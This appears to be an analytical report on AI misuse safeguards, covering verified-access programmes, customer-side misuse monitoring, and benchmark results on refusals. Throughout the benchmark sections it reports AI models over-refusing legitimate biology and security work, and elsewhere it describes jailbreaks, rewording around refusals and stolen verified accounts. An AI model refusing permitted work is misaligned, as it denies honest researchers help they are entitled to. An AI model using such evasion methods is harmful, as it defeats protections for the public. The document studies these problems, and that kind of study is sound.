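| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None set |

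An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration number and describe its security work. It must also attest that its staff use two-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys every week.

Red Team Access requires more paperwork. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. All applicants for this tier must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

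The tester who wants an exploit for a client's payroll server would need Red Team Access. That approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so she would also need a second one, which has a target turnaround of about a week. If she works for herself, she would have to qualify through a registered firm because she can't apply as an individual.

Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay in place. Anthropic keeps the data of most approved users, has people review the conversations that its automated systems flag, and can withdraw access at any time.

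Approval doesn't end false positives. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter to one applicant, Anthropic warned that legitimate work might still trigger blocks and linked to a form for reporting them. Antipov describes security researchers who passed such checks and got a full answer to a request one day and a refusal on another.

The process is also probably too slow to help a security team that first applies during a break-in. Even after approval, most organisations need an administrator to switch the access on, and customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

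Project Glasswing, Anthropic's more exclusive programme, gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that it had roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and 150 in June. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. All three tiers now include Mythos models, though the safeguards still vary by tier. A bug bounty hunter with a passport can therefore apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April.

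### OpenAI's programmes and the gap in biology

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Antipov reports that it covers finding and assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, reverse-engineering software, building tools to detect attacks, and checking patches. Riskier work, such as writing exploits under controlled conditions, needs a higher level of approval. The access OpenAI grants depends on the user's identity, employer, type of work and account security. As at Anthropic, approved users are blocked less often but still face some filters.

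Biologists have fewer ways to get less restricted access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers it to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It also concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Biologists outside such institutions can't use the program, even if they have good reasons for wanting access.

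Forrester lists approved biology researchers among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. In August, Anthropic said it was committed to "trusted access pathways" for other biologists. Later that month, *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. These subscriptions make Claude cheaper for virologists but don't get Fable to answer questions about virology.

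Developers have a reason to be slower in biology. They can close an account within minutes of discovering a mistake, but they can't take back what the user has already learned, and biology has no quick equivalent of a software patch.

### Whom each response burdens

Identity checks are one of several ways to treat a request that might be harmful, and each puts the burden on different people.

| Response | What an honest user bears | What someone who means harm faces |
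|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Rewording or finding another model |
| Fallback | A weaker answer | The same weaker answer |
| Warning | A moment's interruption | A reminder of the risk, but no obstacle |
| Review after the answer | A stranger may read the conversation | An answer now, and perhaps a ban later |
| Monitoring across many requests | Someone stores their data | Difficulty hiding an attack by splitting it up |
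| Identity check | Paperwork, a wait and less privacy | Having to deceive the reviewer, steal an account or recruit an insider |

Honest users lose time at every block, while an identity check takes up most of its time once, when they apply. If an application takes three hours and each block wastes five minutes, applying saves time only after it has prevented 36 blocks. A malware analyst who gets ten blocks a day would reach that point within four days, but a web developer who gets two a year would need 18 years.

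A warning is probably the fairest choice for requests that could do only limited harm. Warnings deterred some casual offenders in the fitness-site trials, and an honest user can dismiss one with a click. They do little to stop anyone determined, so they make more sense for a question about knocking a school website offline than for one about ransomware.

Reviewing exchanges after the model has answered barely burdens honest users if the reviewers are careful, but it comes too late when a single answer could do great damage.

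### Monitoring without reading the conversations

Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over several sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately and then deleting it isn't enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives the example of an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

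This was Anthropic's reason for storing Fable traffic for 30 days. The rule overrode contracts promising business customers that Anthropic would store nothing, which made the models difficult for many of them to use, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks, to solve this problem. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026.

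The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity that suggests stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider reads the flagged conversations. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's team looks up the conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

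A bank's honest employees lose very little under this arrangement. Nothing delays their work, and any colleague who reads a flagged conversation probably has clearance to see the bank's confidential data. But the customer now has to provide staff to review flagged conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

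Reviewing the flagged conversations could be a lot of work. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate for the system. If it performed like the self-assessment method in the earlier example, it would flag 1,077 of every 100,000 conversations, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours. A large bank can manage that, but a small firm might stop reviewing them. Customers also pay for the storage, though Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring.

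The design works best when the customer is honest and the problem is one of its employees, agents or keys. If the company itself is running the attack, the alert goes to the attacker. Limiting the system to eligible customers lowers that risk, and Anthropic could grow suspicious of a company that dismisses every case. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a slightly different approach, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but not the conversation behind it. This should make it harder for a dishonest customer to hide a warning, but it also gives OpenAI a little more information about honest customers.

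### A developer who would not apply

In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer read the identity verification requirements and objected to handing over an identity document, waiting several business days and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

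The complaint about having to show an identity document is accurate for individuals, but the wait should now be shorter than the post suggests. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. Its target for Defense Access is now two days, although actual waits may differ.

The complaint about data retention is only partly right. In *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, Anthropic excluded organisations with zero data retention from the programme. It now requires retention by default but lets organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it. Anthropic already stored the conversations of people on consumer plans before the June rule, so they have no exemption to lose. The complaint is therefore strongest for a business that has promised its clients confidentiality and hasn't received an exemption.

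A more basic problem is that the engineer shouldn't have needed verification. Anthropic says everyday secure development, such as reviewing code and patching known issues, doesn't require it. If the post describes the task correctly, the block was probably a false positive, and the engineer would have had to show a passport to get around Anthropic's mistake. A more precise classifier would fix this for everyone, including people who never apply for verification.

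The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, and used it to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check that the fix worked. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told a similar story in July. Antipov reports that Thompson thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. When an honest user leaves this way, Anthropic loses a customer without gaining any safety, and criminals could make the same switch.

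The post also compares Claude to a kitchen knife, which anyone can buy without an application. Cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine is a closer comparison, because American buyers have to show identification. State laws of this kind didn't measurably reduce drug use, and an identity check on one AI company's model could have as little effect if attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

### People who can't pass the check

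Verification is easiest for organisations that already have certificates, public clients and staff to fill in forms. A new testing firm without one of the stronger proofs has to wait until its registration is a year old. When Mythos 5 launched, Forrester warned that the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity had just widened, partly because of the model's price. The October tiers helped by admitting individuals, but only to the lowest level.

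A university can apply for Defense Access as an organisation, and a student with a paid plan can apply alone. But Defense Access is for people who do security work, and a student trying to enter the field may have little such work to describe. If they can't get help with malware analysis, they may find it harder to gain the experience they need to qualify.

Location can also count against an applicant. In the October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic says it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or force a customer to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, because a government could order a local company to hand over its account. But the explanation lists no countries, so an honest firm can't tell beforehand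 whether its address will rule it out. Foreign power grid operators may also worry that the US government helps review the top tier, because they would have to describe their most sensitive testing to that government.

Some people could pass the check but have good reasons not to try. An unknown software flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a patch exists. Antipov reports that Crowdfense uses leading cloud models mostly to take programs apart and prefers to search for flaws with models on its own machines. Proof of identity would not remove the risk of a leak, although keeping the data in the customer's own storage might help.

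### Stolen accounts and corrupt insiders

A stolen verified account has looser safeguards than an ordinary stolen key, so verification makes some accounts much more valuable to thieves. Attackers can sometimes find out which accounts these are. The security company Mondoo announced that Anthropic had accepted it into the programme, and another company posted its approval letter online.

Anthropic's rules on keys are a sensible response. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. If keys had expired after seven days, they would have had to steal another at least twice. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys.

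On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so an attacker could still gain access by targeting an accountant instead of the security staff. Organisations also attest to many of their own controls. This gives Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who lied, but it doesn't stop a careless one from attesting without checking.

Account borrowing is harder to prevent than account theft because the owner cooperates. A verified user could run requests for a friend or sell answers to strangers. The programme bans customers from serving others without separate approval, and it doesn't yet accept products that let outsiders prompt the model. These limits should make it harder to turn a verified account into another criminal chatbot service, if monitoring detects the traffic.

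Insiders are a bigger concern at the higher tiers. A criminal group could bribe a penetration tester, much as traffickers recruited port staff in Rotterdam. Background checks and limits on the number of users leave fewer people worth bribing, but a background check won't catch someone who has never been in trouble. Monitoring by the employer might, unless the corrupt employee is on the team that reviews the alerts, which is quite possible because people with the loosest safeguards usually work in security.

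A state could also set up its own testing firm. It would need to hire two people with certificates, wait a year and complete some paid jobs for real clients. Anthropic's checks would make this harder and might expose the firm, but an intelligence service is used to setting up front companies.

### Who gains from verification

Established security teams probably benefit most from verification. They are blocked often enough to justify the paperwork, and many already have the documents. Individual defenders benefit too if they are willing to show identification and don't need to write exploits. Verification helps much less for a developer who triggers a classifier by accident, and it does almost nothing for a patient with a medical question, who has no professional status to prove.

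Casual misusers who mean harm are unlikely to send a passport to a company they plan to deceive. Identity checks should also deter many determined but unskilled attackers, who would be giving their names to the people trying to catch them. Verified accounts become a new target mostly for attackers who can steal them, corrupt employees or run a convincing front company. But if Mythos is barely better than the best model these attackers can run without safeguards, a verified account is hardly worth stealing.

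Anthropic's guide has no figures for how many applicants the programme approves, how many honest ones it turns away or how often someone abuses an approved account. The 80% and 5% in the opening example could therefore be much too high or too low. If the programme approved 20% of malicious applicants instead of 5%, it would let in 20 attackers instead of five, probably including the most capable ones.

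## How should a safeguard be tested for whom it stops?

Testers often rate a safeguard by its refusal rate, the share of requests it refuses. But this rate doesn't measure how many people the safeguard stops, because people can ask more than once. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing any harmful request, regardless of who asks or how many times they have tried. Someone who asks once and gives up has a 90% chance of failing. Someone who tries five wordings has only a 59% chance of failing every time (0.9^5), and someone who tries 20 has a 12% chance. The safeguard can therefore stop most casual misusers but very few determined attackers.

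A test made up only of dangerous requests doesn't measure how a safeguard affects honest users, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, acknowledges that frequent refusals don't show how much help honest biologists lose. The model's developers used BioTIER, a test with 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. If every prompt counted equally, a model that refused them all would score 73%, so the two groups need separate scores.

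*BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. It also cites a project that used extra training to reduce wrongful refusals without making the models less safe, so the tradeoff can be eased.

### The same task with different proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set gives a model the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin under strict legal control. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria. If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the third, it is presumably reacting to the protein, since the rest of the task is much the same.

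The researchers sent every prompt to 19 models five times. They measured how well each model told the prompts apart with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused - share of harmless prompts refused

A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. The researchers also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts, which ask for help making something more dangerous and give no legitimate purpose.

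| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J | Clearly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
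| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished harmless prompts from risky ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression rather than a safety improvement, which goes a little too far. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test couldn't show an improvement there. Opus 4.7 may also have resisted jailbreaks better, which the study didn't test. The evidence is much clearer that the change hinders honest biologists.

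J also depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse, so whoever chooses the prompts partly decides which model scores best. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might help to treat poisoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of them at least in part, which gives it a J of 0.13, but it refused nearly all of the 15 clearly harmful prompts. If those replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, its J rises to 0.92, higher than that of any Claude model in the study.

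Counting only refusals also hides partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged or incomplete help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Such answers might be useless to an attacker or might provide everything they need, and the count doesn't show which.

Three of the models, including Mistral Large 3, refused the clearly harmful prompts only once in 75 attempts. If Opus refuses a question, the user can ask one of these models instead. The models' answers may be wrong or less useful, but Opus's refusal rate alone can't show how much its refusals achieved.

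### Dangers hidden in the data

RefusalBench names each protein openly, which a careful attacker might avoid doing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 tasks that read like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard. One is a request for help producing a protein, and only the sequence in an attached file shows that the protein is toxic. Another 61 tasks come from published research and sound more alarming than they are. One is a request for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.

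The team ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (r = 0.91), which suggests that the same crude trigger caused both kinds of refusal.

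Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

This result comes partly from the test's design, because the legitimate tasks tend to contain alarming words and the hazardous ones avoid them. The test therefore can't show that filters generally block honest biologists more often than attackers. But real users may differ in a similar way, since an attacker who expects a filter has a reason to avoid the word "pathogen" that an honest virologist doesn't have.

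Asking the models to judge each task instead of performing it helped only slightly. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the legitimate tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Wintermute and colleagues call the improvement preliminary because the filters left so few runs in which a model could decide for itself.

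A public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should have different refusal rates, so a test result means little without a description of the intended users.

### Setting a limit on wrongful blocks

A developer could decide what share of legitimate requests it is willing to block, then choose the strictest safeguard that stays within that limit. Mahato tried this in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), with a limit of 20% of legitimate biology requests.

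Some models broke the limit before Mahato had added any filter. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the legitimate questions in one dataset, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%. An additional filter can't undo those refusals:

total wrongful blocks = provider's wrongful blocks + added filter's wrongful blocks on what remains

No filter setting could therefore bring either model below 20%. Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none of the same questions.

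In a later test, two of six combinations of a model and an added filter met the limit and still blocked risky prompts more often than harmless ones. The difference came from the model both combinations used, Claude Opus 4.5, which on its own refused risky prompts 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. One filter narrowed that gap by 4.3 points, and the other left it unchanged. Opus had already refused every risky prompt, leaving none for the filters to catch, so the result doesn't show that they would be useless on another model.

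Whether a safeguard meets the limit also depends on which honest requests the tester counts. The two successful combinations blocked no more than 3.7% of ordinary laboratory questions in the final test, but 44.7% and 48.9% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts. On 104 new pairs of harmless and risky questions, they blocked 29.8% and 40.4% of the harmless ones and failed. A developer that tests only easy questions could meet a strict limit while turning away many virologists. Mahato did not measure real-world risk, so the study can't show how much a 20% limit would reduce safety.

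### Which layer did the work?

When a classifier sits in front of a model, a test may count the model's refusals as the classifier's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. With the same classifier, models and collection of harmful requests, the classifier's share of the refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on how much of the request it could read.

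The 99% figure is misleading because the testers showed the classifier the plain request behind a disguised one, which it would not see in real use. In the more realistic test, which gave 41% to 45%, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model refused another 34 to 44. These percentages are the classifier's share of refusals, so they don't measure how much harm it prevented. To find out what a classifier adds, a developer has to run the same attacks with and without it.

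Such comparisons matter because developers usually stack several safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small open-weight model with no added safeguards, with each of seven safeguards alone, and with all seven together.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Best single safeguard | 3% | 26% |
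| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The six extra safeguards stopped about one more attack per 100 and refused 57 more harmless prompts per 100. The difference in attacks stopped is small enough to be due to chance. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

Testing the seven safeguards separately would have missed some of the harmless prompts that the full stack refused. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused another 23% that none had refused alone, because some layers changed what the others received. The researchers had also set the adjustable filters to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but the filters blocked a larger share of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

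These numbers probably don't apply directly to the strongest commercial systems, because the experiment used old models with only about seven billion parameters. A backup layer may also help more against other attacks, since the best single safeguard let through 19% of a second type of attack, compared with 3% of the first.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A refusal matters more if the answer would have given an attacker something new. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to rate what an attacker gains when a hacking safeguard fails. According to Quartz (2026), it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes:

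- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

Evaluators add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that exposes a critical flaw in widely used software.

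A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, finding the flaw would get level 0 today, although it would have counted as a large gain in December 2021. As other tools improve, a safeguard can become less valuable even though it works exactly as before, so developers need to repeat the rating.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that removes a model's safeguards across many attack tasks gets level 4, while a database attack that common tutorials already explain gets level 0.

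Discoverability is useful for predicting how many people might use a jailbreak, but less useful for judging what one well-funded group could do with it. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores 0 for discoverability, even if a state has already done that work and has the technique. Evaluators can correct for this by raising the overall level, but only if they know about the group.

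Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak scale with CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. It argues that a jailbreak scale will face similar problems, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. It also worries that the scale won't be credible if AI companies maintain it, since it rates their own products.

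Security teams now supplement CVSS severity scores with estimates of how likely someone is to exploit a flaw within 30 days. The equivalent for AI safeguards would be an estimate of how many people try to misuse a model and how much effort they are willing to put in.

### How long would an attacker keep trying?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whom a safeguard stops. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. In the proposed design, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long each one takes. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total. Experts then estimate how much time attackers would be willing to spend and how likely they would be to succeed.

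Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A harmful project takes ten weeks without AI and four weeks with an unguarded model. Safeguards add three weeks of work on jailbreaks, for a total of seven. Of 100 people considering the project, 40 would attempt it if it took four weeks, 20 if it took seven and 10 if it took ten. The unguarded model raises the number of attempts from 10 to 40, and the safeguards reduce it to 20.

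Even perfect safeguards would not stop the 10 people who would carry on without AI. Safeguards that could be jailbroken in only an hour would stop almost none of the 40.

The method usefully turns red-team hours into a prediction about people, but it covers only novices with less than $30,000, and important inputs come from expert judgement. Because attackers may find faster ways to attack, Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing after release and respond before the estimated risk crosses the limit.

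### Counting harm by group

To include determined attackers and rival models, an evaluator could estimate the harm prevented separately for each group:

harm prevented = attempts × harm each × share blocked × (1 - share who go elsewhere × relative harm done there)

An attempt is a person's whole plan, not a single request, so someone who gets through on the fifth try doesn't count as blocked. "Harm each" is the average harm an attempt does if nothing stops it. "Relative harm" is the harm a blocked person does elsewhere, as a fraction of what they would have done using the guarded model, so a value of 0.7 means they still do 70% of the damage.

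Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, again with invented numbers:

| | Casual misusers | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Harm each | 1 | 50 |
| Share blocked | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Share of blocked people who go elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Relative harm done there | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harm prevented | about 787 | 925 |

For casual misusers, the calculation is 900 × 1 × 0.95 × (1 - 0.10 × 0.8), or about 787. For determined attackers, it is 100 × 50 × 0.5 × (1 - 0.9 × 0.7), or 925.

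The safeguard blocks 855 casual misusers and 50 determined attackers. About 770 of the casual misusers give up, but only five of the determined attackers do. Casual misusers make up more than 99% of the people who give up, but determined attackers account for 54% of the harm prevented.

Most of the benefit in the determined group comes from people who don't give up. The five who give up would have caused 250 units of harm. The other 45 switch to a substitute and each cause 35 units instead of 50, which prevents another 675. If the substitute becomes as good as the guarded model, the relative harm rises to 1 and the safeguard prevents only 250 units of harm in this group.

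The overall block rate doesn't show whom a safeguard stops. In the example, the safeguard blocks 90.5% of attempts. If it stopped no determined attackers, the block rate would fall only to 85.5%, but the harm prevented would fall by more than half.

A test should compare the total harm prevented with the cost to honest users. If each unit of harm is valued at $100, the safeguard prevents about $171,000 of harm. If it also blocks 60,000 honest requests at a cost of $2 each, or $120,000 in total, its net benefit is about $51,000. Once determined attackers have an equally good substitute, the safeguard prevents only about $104,000 of harm, which is less than it costs. The developer could then make it worthwhile again by halving the wrongful blocks, as long as this let no more attackers through.

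The formula also shows which improvements would prevent the most harm. Blocking every casual misuser instead of 95% would prevent about 41 more units of harm. If the relative harm for determined attackers fell from 0.7 to 0.5, perhaps because rival companies improved their safeguards, that would prevent 450 more units.

Relative harm can also exceed 1. If determined attackers moved to a private model that nobody could monitor and did 20% more damage there, blocking them would add 200 units of harm. The formula is only a starting point, because it leaves out attackers who never try because they expect to fail, and the value of delaying or arresting those who do try. An average harm of 50 also poorly describes a group in which nearly everyone does little damage and one person might start a pandemic.

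### Measuring the unknown terms

Almost no one has measured what share of people blocked by AI safeguards go elsewhere, or how much harm they do there. Developers can count only the misuse attempts they detect, and estimates of the harm per attempt are mostly guesswork. Red-team tests measure how often a safeguard blocks experts, but provide much less evidence about other groups.

The share blocked is probably the easiest estimate to improve. A developer could pay people with different levels of skill to attempt the same tasks, for example giving beginners an hour, hobbyists a week and experts a month. Giving other testers only the next-best model would provide a rough estimate of relative harm, much like the comparison behind the uplift formula. However, paid testers don't risk arrest, and they may continue after a real casual misuser would have lost interest.

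To observe real users, a developer would need to run a field test. It could give a new classifier to randomly chosen accounts a few weeks before the rest. During those weeks, it could monitor both groups with the same system, without telling users which classifier they had. If it relied on each group's own classifier to measure misuse, a better classifier might find more misuse and appear to have caused it.

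Such a test would need many accounts because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 in every million accounts would normally misuse the model, and the new classifier reduces this to 80. With a million accounts in each group, the difference between the groups would typically vary by about 13 cases at random, so a fall of 20 could easily be chance. With four million in each group, the fall would be 80 cases, from 400 to 320, and the typical variation about 27, so the effect would be fairly clear.

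It would also be unethical for a developer to remove protection against biological weapons for a staged test, so such tests would suit borderline requests better. Testing the wording of refusals would be safer still, because every version withholds the answer. Some users could get a plain refusal and others a refusal that reminds them of the law or of monitoring, as in the warning trials. The developer could then see which users try again, but not which ones ask another company's model.

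Following up blocked accounts would help show whom a safeguard stops. Guru and colleagues' records of banned accounts are a possible starting point, but they leave out people who gave up after one refusal. A better sample would include everyone whom a classifier blocked, even once. Reviewers could check a random selection over the next three months and record who stopped, who reworded the request, who switched to an older model and who returned under another name. They could also use a short survey to ask honest users how much time they lost and where they went instead, though few criminals would answer it truthfully.

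The follow-up needs a comparison group, because many people would have stopped asking without being blocked. If the classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above 0.80, users whose requests scored 0.79 and 0.81 should be very similar, so the block probably caused any difference in what they do next. This works only near the cut-off, where many users are likely to be honest, so it would measure the harm to honest users better than the effect on obvious attackers.

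To see whether misuse moves between services, companies would have to share counts based on the same definitions. Suppose confirmed cases at one company fall from 500 a month to 300 after it tightens a safeguard, while cases at its rivals rise from 400 to 480. If nothing else changed, 80 of the 200 missing cases, or 40%, moved to rivals. Criminologists' displacement quotient could adjust this estimate for wider trends by using a type of misuse that the change didn't affect as a control. The estimate would still leave out anyone who moved to a privately run open-weight model, and it would be too high if some of the rise at rivals came from better detection.

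The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally. It also wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, a government centre that tests AI models, to meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground. These meetings could be a place to share counts of confirmed misuse and wrongly blocked users. Those counts would be needed alongside jailbreak reports, which show that a technique exists but not how many people use it.

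Fable 5's withdrawal from 12 June to 1 July 2026 provided an unplanned test, because it removed the model from honest users and attackers at the same time. Researchers could compare misuse of older Claude models and rival services before, during and after the withdrawal. If attackers had depended on Fable, some should have appeared elsewhere in June and perhaps returned in July.

But the model had been available for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it. It also returned with a stricter classifier, so July is a poor comparison with early June. The episode is probably more useful for measuring what honest users lost, since many had moved their work to Fable immediately and had to move it back. For attackers, the August change that loosened the biology classifier may be a better test, because the model remained available and the change affected some subjects much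 more than others.
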